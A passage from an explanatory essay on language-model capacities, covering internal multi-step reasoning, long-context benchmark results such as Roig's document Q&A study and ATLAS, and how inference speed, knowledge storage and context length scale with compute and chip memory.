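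The failure happens because chance enters a language model's output only when the software picks the next token. Everything in the model's cache follows from its parameters and the text, apart from tiny rounding differences. The model can therefore hold an unwritten result that follows from the text, but it can't make a random choice and keep it without writing it down. Writing the choice down, even in a note that the user never sees, mostly solves the problem.

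### Thinking without writing

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) provides evidence that models hold results they haven't written. The researchers built a tool that uses a model's activations to estimate which words it is ready to say at some point. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the tool's top result was "orange". When they instead asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though the model wrote neither.

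The model also used such results. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it first has to identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers replaced the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, the same kind of swap produced the expected new answer for 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions. Anthropic reports that when the researchers blocked these patterns altogether, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

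About 25 of the patterns were active at a time, roughly six times the human figure, but the two numbers may not be directly comparable. The tool counts single words, including near-synonyms and words for the activity itself, such as "imagine" and "thinking", and several of these may belong to what a psychologist would call one chunk. The researchers also consider the tool only approximate.

Another way to measure the workspace is to count how many steps a model can take before it has to write something down. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this in *The Depth Ceiling* with a map in which several paths of equal length lead out from a centre. The model had to name the first stop on the way to a given endpoint without writing out any steps. Because the paths look alike from the centre, the model had to trace the right one internally.

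| Model | Deepest planning it learned, in steps |
|---|---|
| Small model trained only on this task | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, from examples in the prompt, with hidden reasoning off | 7 |

The scoring was lenient, since a model needed only to do detectably better than chance. But these numbers show what models discovered from being told whether the final answer was right, and models may be able to carry out longer plans than they can discover. Models that learned five steps managed up to eight when tested on longer paths. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small models reached at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long paths. When they trained their own models to write out the path, those models solved 20-step problems after only 20 rounds of training.

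The number of layers is one reason for the limit. A model has to finish one step before it can use the result in the next, and *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that a model's depth strictly limits how many steps it can take without writing down a result. In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 one step at a time, with 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the tool's list at successively later layers. Writing a result down lets the model start again from the first layer with that result in its context.

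Smaller models can struggle with questions that take only two steps of reasoning. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) reports a test in which researchers gave models three people's birth years, told them that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of the second group was born. All the facts needed were in seven short sentences in the models' context. Most models did little better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Models with 8 billion parameters and the standard design, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 per cent, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when the question came with 500 tokens of unrelated text.

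## Testing how much of a context window a model can use

In the last experiment above, small models lost most of their advantage over guessing when the input included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Stronger models can handle far longer inputs, but their accuracy also tends to fall as the input grows. An advertised context window is therefore a measure of how much input a model can accept, and only a test can show how much of it the model can use.

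### Finding the usable length

A tester chooses a task, such as answering questions about a company's contracts. She writes questions that each depend on a fixed number of passages, then adds unrelated contracts to make inputs of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 tokens and so on. At each length she moves the relevant passages so they appear equally often near the start, in the middle and near the end. The usable length is the longest input at which accuracy stays above a level she set in advance.

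Moving the passages can change the result considerably. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of questions correctly when the passage is near either end and 65 per cent when it is in the middle. A test that always puts the passage at the end gives a score of 95 per cent, while one that uses all three positions equally gives 85. Scores are also less precise when a test has few questions. With 100 questions at each length, a score of 85 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points, so a drop of 3 points between two lengths could easily be due to chance.

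How much of a context window counts as usable also depends on the minimum accuracy the tester sets. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured how accurately open models answered questions about collections of documents. The last two columns below apply two accuracy minimums to the results.

| Model | Accuracy at 32,000 tokens | At 128,000 | At 200,000 | Longest tested length with at least 80% | With at least 90% |
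|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% | 200,000 | 32,000 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% | 128,000 | 32,000 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% | 128,000 | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 61.6% | 32,000 | None |

At a threshold of 90 per cent, Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 have the same usable length, even though only GLM 4.6 fails badly at 200,000 tokens. It is therefore better to publish accuracy at every length along with the usable length.

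### Why finding one sentence is not enough

In the best-known test of long inputs, called needle in a haystack, the tester plants one sentence in a long text and asks the model for the information in it. The sentence often looks out of place, and the model needs nothing else in the text to answer. If the question repeats words from the sentence, a keyword search could find it too.

A model that fails this test clearly can't use its whole input. In *MSA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran eight versions of the test, some with several needles, and a small Qwen3 model scored only 25 per cent at a million tokens. Passing is less informative, since Qwen3 Next was nearly perfect on these tests up to 128,000 tokens but got about one document question in eight wrong at that length in Roig's study.

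Counting is harder because the model has to find every relevant item. If it has a 98 per cent chance of finding each of 20 contracts with a certain supplier, it will answer a question about one of them correctly 98 per cent of the time, but it will find all 20 only 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰). Comparing is hard for the same reason, since a single overlooked invoice could be the largest. Errors also accumulate in questions with several steps. If a contract names a parent company and another document gives that company's address, the model has to find the name before it can look for the address. With a 95 per cent chance of success at each step, it completes four steps 81 per cent of the time.

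A question about something that isn't in the text is also a good test. To answer it correctly, the model has to rule out every part of the input as a source and report that the information is missing.

### Questions about invented documents

Roig, of Kamiwaza AI, used all these kinds of question. Software filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents, so Roig knew every answer in advance and the models could not have learned the facts in training.

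Of the 35 models in the study, 26 took the test at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Their accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. Only a model with 1 billion parameters improved, and it scored below 30 per cent at both lengths. Eleven models also took the test at 200,000 tokens, where they scored 23.9 points lower on average than at 32,000.

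Accuracy fell most on questions that drew on several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy on facts from a single document fell from 92.9 per cent at 32,000 tokens to 81.7 per cent at 200,000. Its accuracy on questions across documents, such as counting and comparing, fell from 93.1 to 60.7 per cent. But the longer collections contained more documents, so these questions probably involved more items, and part of the larger drop may have come from the questions being harder.

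Models also became more likely to invent answers as the context grew. GLM 4.6 made up an answer to 7 per cent of questions about missing information at 32,000 tokens, 14 per cent at 128,000 and 72 per cent at 200,000. At the longest length, every model made up answers to at least 10 per cent of these questions.

These results probably overstate the models' performance somewhat, because Roig tried four settings for how randomly a model picks each token and reported the best result for each model and length. On the other hand, all the models date from 2024 and 2025, and Roig tested none of the leading closed models.

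### From 8,000 to a million tokens

In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested leading closed models, with inputs of up to a million tokens. They compared 26 models, counting a few twice because they ran them with and without reasoning. They gave each model seven kinds of task at up to eight lengths, starting at 8,000 tokens and doubling each time.

Three of the tasks are basic operations: picking out the right passage from eight similar ones, combining scattered facts, and tracing links in a network. The other four are closer to practical work: answering questions from documents, learning to classify items from examples, understanding code, and remembering long conversations.

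For each task, ATLAS averages the accuracy over the whole range of lengths:

score = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

where sᵢ is the accuracy at length ℓᵢ. Because the lengths double, the step from 512,000 to a million tokens covers half of the range and so determines half of the million-token score.

| Model | Basic tasks, 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Basic tasks, 8,000 to 1 million | Practical tasks, 8,000 to 128,000 | Practical tasks, 8,000 to 1 million |
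|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 | 65.7 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 58.7 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.4 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 66.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.1 | 46.4 | 69.5 | 45.0 |
| GLM-4.7, no reasoning | 43.4 | 16.9 | 45.8 | 9.9 |

The first four models score within about 3 points of each other on basic tasks up to 128,000 tokens, but they are 20 points apart when the range extends to a million. These averages include short inputs, so accuracy at a million tokens alone is generally lower than the figures in the table.

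Some of the sharpest drops in score occurred because the testing software cut the middle out of inputs that were too long for a model's context window, so the model never received part of the text. Huang and colleagues warn that this can look like a failure to use long inputs, as with Claude Opus 4.5, whose overall score fell from 66 at 128,000 tokens to 54 at 256,000. Both problems are equally bad for someone who needs to process such a document in one go, but a larger window would fix only the missing text.

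Long inputs can also weaken some of a model's abilities more than others. When the range extended to a million tokens, GPT-5.2's score for picking out the right passage fell from 88 to 47, and its score for answering questions from documents fell from 75 to 31, but it still scored 98 at learning from examples. Code scores fell less than most, perhaps because many questions about code depend on a small part of it.

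Results on the basic tasks only moderately predict results on the practical ones. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 ranked third on the basic tasks and twelfth on the practical ones, while Kimi K2.6 ranked eighteenth on the basic tasks and sixth on the practical ones. Someone choosing a model to review contracts should therefore test it on contracts. ATLAS did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

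### Harder tasks at the same length

Length is only one source of difficulty. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, made the task harder while keeping the input at about 128,000 tokens. They gave models a list of about 26,000 made-up words and asked them to find the only five consecutive words that were in alphabetical order. In some versions they added eight decoys, each a run of five words in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair.

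| Task, with reasoning set to high | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the run of five words | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest run in the list | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find the run, with decoys scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Find the run, with the same decoys grouped around it | 98% | 70% | 64% |

In the second task the answer is still a run of five words, but the model has to check the whole list to make sure that no other run is longer.

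The main cause of failure was a limit of 16,000 tokens on what a model could write, including its reasoning. The words averaged about five tokens each, so a model could not have copied out the list, let alone compared every pair of neighbours in writing. It had to do most of the checking internally, which models do poorly when a task takes many steps. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score on the first task rose from 62 to 92 per cent. A higher limit also raised scores on the harder versions, but they stayed below those on the basic one. Claude Opus 4.6 did not always benefit. On five questions where it had run out of space, it was given a limit of 64,000 tokens. It ran out again on some, and on the others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then declined to answer.

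Jain and Velingker also made the words shorter, so that 60,000 of them fitted into the same number of tokens. Even with the higher limit, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92 to 10 per cent. Inputs with the same number of tokens can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, which makes it hard to lengthen a text without changing its difficulty.

A short computer program could solve every version of this task almost instantly, and a model that can run code could write one. The scores measure what models can do by reading and reasoning alone, so they are a better guide to work that no simple program can do, such as finding two contradictory clauses in a contract.

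### Why accuracy falls

One proposed cause is distraction by irrelevant text. In the standard design, each attention head divides its attention among all the tokens it can see, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose the relevant token has a relevance score of s and N irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0. The relevant token's share is then

eˢ ÷ (eˢ + N)

If s is 10, the relevant token's share is 73 per cent among 8,000 irrelevant tokens, 15 per cent among 128,000 and 2 per cent among a million. A model can compensate by giving the relevant token a higher score. A score of 15 would raise its share among a million to 77 per cent. This works less well when the irrelevant text resembles the relevant text, because both then get high scores.

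The experiment with decoys only partly supports this explanation. Eight scattered decoys ruined the results, but the same eight did no harm when they surrounded the answer. Jain and Velingker suggest that the group forms a distinctive region, which the model can find and then examine closely. If so, the arrangement of distracting text matters as much as the amount.

The position of information in the input is another likely cause. Roig cites *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues, which found that models have trouble with information in the middle of long inputs. A user who knows which documents are most important can partly get around this by placing them near the beginning or the end.

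Models may also have had too little training on long texts. To use a fact from far back in a text, a model must have learned how tokens that far apart relate. A training text of 128,000 tokens contains 127,999 pairs of neighbouring tokens, but only 1,000 pairs that are 127,000 tokens apart. Most training texts are much shorter and contain no such pairs. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes the gap between advertised and usable length to this shortage.

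Uzunoglu and colleagues found that more training on long texts can make a model worse at other things. They compared versions of two open models, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, that differed in context length. The long-context versions consistently did worse on ordinary tests with short inputs, although they had trained on more data.

To study the cause, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained small models on the same 10 billion tokens of books and varied only the context length. Scores on language understanding and general knowledge peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined. They think a model stores less information in its parameters when its context contains plenty of relevant text. A fine-tuning experiment fits this explanation. Models trained with relevant documents beside each question did better when tested with helpful documents, but worse when tested with none or with misleading ones.

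None of these tests used long documents, so they show a possible drawback of long-context training but don't explain why models fail on long inputs. The largest model the researchers trained themselves had 750 million parameters, about a 1,400th as many as Mistral Large 4. The effect may be smaller or start at a different length in large models.

### A memory of 100 million tokens

Chen and colleagues designed Memory Sparse Attention to avoid both distraction and the shortage of long training texts. Their model processes each document separately and numbers its tokens from the start of that document, so adding documents does not produce position numbers that did not occur in training. It then shrinks the key-value cache by averaging the entries for each group of 64 tokens. To answer a question, the model uses only the 16 documents that match it best.

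The model trained on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. On questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search-engine queries, its score fell by less than 9 per cent as the memory grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens. Chen and colleagues point out that 100 million tokens is close to human scale, since Landauer's billion bits would equal 200 to 300 million tokens at 3 to 5 bits each. But Landauer estimated usable capacity, while 100 million tokens is the model's raw capacity.

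The test does not show that the model can reason over 100 million tokens, because a typical search query needs only one or a few passages. Even if the 16 chosen documents had 1,000 tokens each, the model would use less than 0.02 per cent of its memory. It could not reliably count 500 matching contracts after retrieving only 16. The needle tests went only to a million tokens, the length at which the model scored 95 per cent.

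For questions with several steps, the model can search repeatedly, adding the documents it finds to the question each time. This helped on some tests, but on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions with a memory of 1.4 million tokens, the model scored 2.2 out of 5, while the best conventional search system, using a much larger language model, scored 2.6. The model also depends on rereading the original text of the documents it finds. When Chen and colleagues removed that step from an earlier version, its average score on four tests fell from 3.7 to 2.3. The design works much like a search engine built into a model, which is useful but different from taking 100 million tokens into account at once.

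### Comparing models with people

All of these studies compare models with each other. There is one human result for LongBench v2, which ATLAS includes as a separate test at fixed lengths. It has 503 four-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Its developers, Bai and colleagues, reported that human experts answered 53.7 per cent correctly with a 15-minute limit. Allowing for guesses, they knew about 38 per cent of the answers.

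At 238 words a minute, a person reads about 3,600 words in 15 minutes, which is less than half the shortest text. The experts must have skimmed or searched, so their score mostly reflects how well people find information in a hurry and is a poor estimate of what they could do after reading everything.

A fair test would give models and people documents that neither had seen, preferably invented ones like Roig's. Both would answer questions about single facts, counts, comparisons and missing information, with the same instructions about guessing and the same access to the text.

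| What the person may use | Matching condition for the model |
|---|---|
| The text, with no search function or notes | The text in its context, with no tools or written reasoning |
| The text, a search function, notes and a spreadsheet | The text, a search tool, written reasoning and code |
| Only what she remembers after reading | Only what fine-tuning on the text has added to its parameters |
| Only the notes she took while reading | Only the notes it wrote while reading |

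The time allowed matters just as much. An average adult needs about 7 hours to read 128,000 tokens once and 56 hours to read a million, while leading models can process either in well under a minute. A single time limit would therefore largely determine the result. Reporting people's scores after an hour, a day and a week, alongside the time the model took, would be more useful. Such a test would be expensive, since 20 people would need about 140 hours in total to read 128,000 tokens just once.

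The result would probably differ by task. Given an hour each, a model would almost certainly find more facts in a million tokens than a person would. Given a week, a careful person who went through 500 contracts one by one and kept a tally might count them more accurately than a model that read them all at once. A model that used the same method could remove much of that advantage.

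## How each advantage grows with more compute

Developers can increase all three capacities by spending more on compute, the arithmetic needed to make and run a model, but the gains differ. Ten times as many chips can run ten times as many instances, though each answer doesn't arrive much faster. Ten times the training compute, split evenly between a bigger model and more text, gives about three times as many parameters. Ten times the compute per document lets a model with the standard design read a document about four times as long.

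### Adding instances

Instances can work independently, so their total output grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips. In the earlier example, four Rubin chips running Mistral Large 4 could generate up to 8,700 tokens per second for 100 users, so forty chips could generate up to 87,000 for 1,000 users.

A provider needs enough customers to keep the chips busy. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a 1.6-terabyte model on 20 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Fetching the parameters takes about 27 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one request takes 0.05 milliseconds. The chips could do the arithmetic for about 500 requests in the time of one fetch. A provider with only one customer would pay for the same 27 milliseconds of chip time to produce a single token.

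The world's supply of chips limits total output. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 could together read 70 million terabytes per second from memory. If they all ran Mistral Large 4 in batches of 100, they would read about 10 gigabytes per token and could write 7 billion tokens per second. That is slightly less than one token, or about 3.4 bits, per second for each person alive, which is close to the speed of an average typist. Larger batches would raise the total, but many of the chips are used for training, and Epoch AI notes that some may never be used at all.

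### Why a single stream speeds up slowly

Using more chips for one stream shortens the time needed to fetch parameters, but the chips then spend longer exchanging results. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, modelled this trade-off. In the simplest version, which assumes a short input and a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token), the time per token is

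L × R × 2h × (√n − 1) + P ÷ (n × B)

where L is the number of layers, R is the number of exchanges per layer, h is the time for a message between two chips, n is the number of chips, P is the size of the parameters in bytes, and B is each chip's memory bandwidth. The delay grows with √n because about √n chips take part in each exchange.

For Llama 3 70B on H100 chips, L is 80, R is 4, h is one microsecond, P is 140 GB and B is 3.3 terabytes per second. The formula gives these speeds:

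| Chips | Exchanging results | Fetching parameters | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 |

Beyond about 26 chips, adding more of the same hardware makes the stream slower. Erdil's full model includes a delay of 6.8 microseconds at the start of each exchange, which adds about 2 milliseconds per token. The maximum speed in this model is 152 tokens per second, even with the parameters rounded to 8 bits.

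Faster memory also helps less than the simple limit of bandwidth divided by bytes suggests. If a provider always uses the best number of chips, the time per token falls only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth cuts that time by about 20 per cent. Groq's chips fit this pattern. They have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, but Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest service on NVIDIA chips.

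Larger models are slower, but not in proportion to their size. Erdil's rule of thumb is that a dense model's speed falls with the square root of its parameter count. Starting from 400 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rule predicts 135 for one with 70 billion and 56 for one with 405 billion. Both predictions were consistent with the fastest services on NVIDIA hardware in 2024. He warns that the close match is partly luck, because the calculation omits several effects that happen to cancel out.

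### What speed costs

Delays in sending messages between chips limit how much faster an AI system can write when it uses more chips. Sending data between chips also takes longer with large batches, so fast services have to use small batches, which cost more per token. Without these delays, extra speed would be cheap. Erdil describes an earlier argument that eight times as many chips could write four times as fast, which would only double the cost per token.

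Erdil assumed that customers value a token in proportion to its speed raised to some power, and found that a power of about 3 fitted the market. At that power, a customer would pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed. The table shows his calculations of the speeds providers would choose for customers who value speed highly, and the maximum speeds they could achieve. He assumed speculative decoding and H100 chips that cost $2 an hour.

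| Model | Maximum tokens per second | Speed a provider would choose | Cost per million tokens at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 61 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 116 | $1.10 |

The chosen speeds are 50 to 57 per cent of the maximum, so a provider with more money could roughly double the speed of one stream before reaching this hardware's limits. New hardware raises the limits slowly. Erdil found that speed at a fixed cost per token rose by about 25 per cent per generation across three generations of NVIDIA chips.

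### Storage and training compute

Long-term memory depends on training compute, which for a dense model is approximately

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers get the best model for a given amount of training compute by increasing parameters and text at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. The number of parameters then grows with the square root of compute. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. With 100 times the compute, a developer could train a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, the larger model would have a capacity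 of 2 trillion bits, compared with 200 billion for the smaller one.

The number of questions it could answer would rise much less. On Li's test of obscure facts, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points. Li attributes this to a few facts appearing very often on the web and most appearing rarely, so a bigger model mainly gains rarer facts. Li also cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

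Newer models did no better on Li's questions than older models of the same size. By contrast, Li cites an estimate that models' ability per parameter on standard tests doubles every three and a half months.

### Sparse models, small models and limited text

A mixture of experts can store more information for the same training compute, because that compute depends on the active parameters rather than the total. Mistral Large 4 needs about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 49 billion parameters, which could store 98 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 1.5 bits per parameter for a mixture of experts. At that rate, Mistral Large 4's 1.05 trillion parameters could store about 1.6 trillion bits, or 16 times as much.

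The saving has limits. If a developer doubled the number of experts but still used four per token, each expert would train on half as much text and might need longer training to learn the same facts. The provider would also need nearly twice as much chip memory to hold the model, even though most experts would be idle for any one token.

Many developers make the opposite trade-off and train a small model for longer, because it costs less to run. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a 77-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model would have nearly ten times the capacity but need nearly ten times the arithmetic for every token it read or wrote.

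The difference in stored facts would probably be smaller, because the larger model would be trained on each fact about a tenth as often. In the biography experiments, reducing exposures from 1,000 to 100 halved storage per parameter. If the same happened here, the larger model would store about five times as much as the smaller one.

The supply of text also limits growth. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimates the stock of public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens and projects that language models will have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a dense model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. This is 54 times the compute of the largest training run known to Epoch AI, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for the largest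 models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach this size in about two and a half years.

After that, a developer could spend all additional compute on parameters, so capacity would grow in direct proportion to compute. But there would be little new text to fill it. Repeating old text would help a model retain facts it had seen only a few times, but could not teach it unpublished facts.

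Developers of closed models disclose neither parameter counts nor training tokens, so there are no published data on how fast storage has grown in these models. If developers had split the fivefold annual growth in compute evenly between parameters and training tokens, parameters would have grown about 2.2-fold per year. The rate would have been quite different for developers who used sparse models or trained small models for longer.

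### What a longer context costs

Working memory grows with inference compute instead. The key-value cache grows in proportion to the length of the input, and the arithmetic for attention grows with its square. Erdil's formula for attention arithmetic, applied to a whole input of n tokens, gives

2 × layers × heads × head dimension × n²

For Llama 3.1 70B, that is 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × n². The model accepts only 128,000 tokens, but the table shows what a million tokens would require with the same design.

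| Llama 3.1 70B | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | 33 GB | 328 GB | 10 times |
| Operations with the parameters | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 10 times |
| Operations for attention | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 100 times |
| Total operations to read the input | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.45 × 10¹⁸ | 54 times |

An H100 at its full speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second would read the shorter input in 27 seconds and the longer one in 24 minutes. Splitting the input avoids most of the extra arithmetic. If the million tokens were 500 contracts of 2,000 tokens each, reading them one at a time would take about a tenth of the arithmetic needed to read them together.

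Writing becomes more expensive too, because the chips have to fetch the whole cache for each new token. Erdil calculates the cost for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters and a cache of about 360 kilobytes per token. At 100,000 tokens of context, the cache is 36 GB and the parameters are 244 GB. Users can share the cost of fetching the parameters, but each has a separate cache, so with more than seven users, most of the data fetched is cache. Generating a million output tokens means fetching 36 million gigabytes of cache, which takes an H100 about three hours and costs $6.06. With a million tokens of context, this rises to about $61, before any other costs.

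### Cheaper kinds of attention

Developers have several ways to reduce these costs, and many models combine them.

| Design | What it saves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped heads | Cache size, by sharing keys and values | Accuracy, if the groups are too large |
| Compressed cache | Cache size, by storing a shorter code for each token | Extra arithmetic for attention |
| Sparse attention | Arithmetic, by comparing fewer tokens | Any relevant token that the selection misses |
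| Recurrent memory | Both, by keeping a fixed-size record | Detail from earlier in the text |

Grouping heads also lets the chip do more arithmetic with each number it fetches. With 16-bit numbers, it does one operation per byte for each head in a group, so Llama's groups of eight give 8 operations per byte. An H100 can do about 300, so it uses less than 3 per cent of its arithmetic capacity when attention dominates. Erdil estimates that removing the bottleneck would take groups of about 100, but groups that large would make the model less accurate.

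Erdil expected DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache, to cost about a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2 to run on long inputs at low speed. But compression makes each comparison use 512 numbers instead of 128, which quadruples the arithmetic for attention. Arithmetic can then replace memory as the bottleneck at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. Compression therefore helps most when memory is the scarcer resource, and the arithmetic for attention still grows with the square of the input length.

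Sparse attention reduces that growth. A quick scoring step picks the earlier tokens most likely to matter, and the model fully compares the new token only with those. Picking 2,000 tokens out of a million cuts the number of full comparisons by a factor of 500. The overall saving is smaller because the scoring step may still have to process every earlier token, and the model has to keep the whole cache in case other parts of it matter for later tokens. Chen and colleagues rate one such design as highly precise but too resource-intensive for 100 million tokens.

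A recurrent model updates a fixed-size record as it reads instead of keeping a separate entry for each token, so each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. If the record is the size of Llama's cache for 1,000 tokens, or 328 MB, then after a million tokens each one has on average a thousandth of the space it would have in the full cache. The model has to select what to keep before the question arrives, like a person who takes notes during a lecture and can't hear it again. Chen and colleagues rate these designs low on precision for this reason, though they were promoting a rival design. Mixing recurrent layers with ordinary ones is a common compromise, but the ordinary layers still need a cache that grows with the input.

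### Trends in chips and context windows

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that memory bandwidth and capacity each doubled every four years across 47 accelerators, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. Memory bandwidth has since improved faster in NVIDIA's leading chips. The figures for the first three chips come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and those for Rubin come from NVIDIA.

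| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

In the roughly four years from the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth rose 6.6-fold, doubling about every year and a half, and capacity rose 3.6-fold, doubling about every two years. Arithmetic speed on 8-bit numbers rose almost ninefold, so the gap between arithmetic and memory widened further.

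Growth in the number of chips matters even more for total output. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. Their total memory bandwidth grew 4.1-fold per year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic capacity alone. The agent figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, so it is the better guide to how many instances the world can run. Even so, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

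Context windows grew faster than any of these for a while. Epoch AI found that the longest windows grew about 30-fold per year between mid-2023 and mid-2025, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 50. That trend did not continue for the leading models of late 2026, which still have windows of about a million tokens. At the earlier rate, a million-token window in June 2025 would have grown to more than 100 million tokens by November 2026. Two plausible reasons for the slowdown are the compute that attention requires and the difficulty of using such long inputs.

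Epoch AI also estimated the longest input at which models answered 80 per cent of questions correctly on two tests, one on understanding stories and one on finding passages in a conversation. For the best models, this length rose more than 250-fold in the nine months to June 2025. The rate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 200-fold to 20,000-fold per year. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was listed twice, as experimental and as preview, with usable lengths of 123,000 and 14,000 tokens. The top result, 877,000 tokens for the June version, is partly extrapolated, because the story test stopped at 192,000. When the conversation contained eight similar passages instead of two, the same model stayed above 80 per cent only at 8,000 tokens.

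Llama 4 Scout had the largest window in the set, 10 million tokens, but a usable length of only 464 tokens. No comparable estimates are available for the leading closed models of late 2026.

### What ten times the compute buys

Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of Llama 3.1 70B, each writing 100 tokens per second and working from a 100,000-token document. With ten times as much compute, the company could run more instances, train a larger model, or give each instance a longer document.

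| | Now | Ten times as many instances | Ten times the training compute | Ten times the compute per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens written per second | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens per second from one instance | 100 | 100 | 56 | 100 |
| Storage at 2 bits per parameter | 140 billion bits | 140 billion bits | 440 billion bits | 140 billion bits |
| Document length | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |

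More instances give the largest gain if the company has many separate jobs. Going from a thousand instances to ten thousand hardly helps with a single job that is 90 per cent divisible, like the one in the earlier example, where the speed-up rises only from 9.91 to 9.99.

Training a larger model raises storage 3.2-fold, assuming the company can also find 3.2 times as much useful text. By Li's measure, the model's score on the obscure questions would rise by about 8 percentage points. The larger model needs 3.2 times as much arithmetic and memory traffic per token, so the same chips produce about a third as much text. By Erdil's square-root rule, each stream slows to 56 tokens per second. To keep its output the same, the company would therefore have to spend part of the budget on running the model. A mixture of experts would add storage with less loss of speed, but it would need more memory.

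The document can be only four times as long because attention takes up a growing share of the arithmetic as the document gets longer. A design whose compute grew in proportion to length would allow a million tokens. In either case, the company would have to test whether the model could use the additional text.

Companies can reach such budgets fairly quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold per year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, spending would grow tenfold in about 20 months at Anthropic and 25 at OpenAI.

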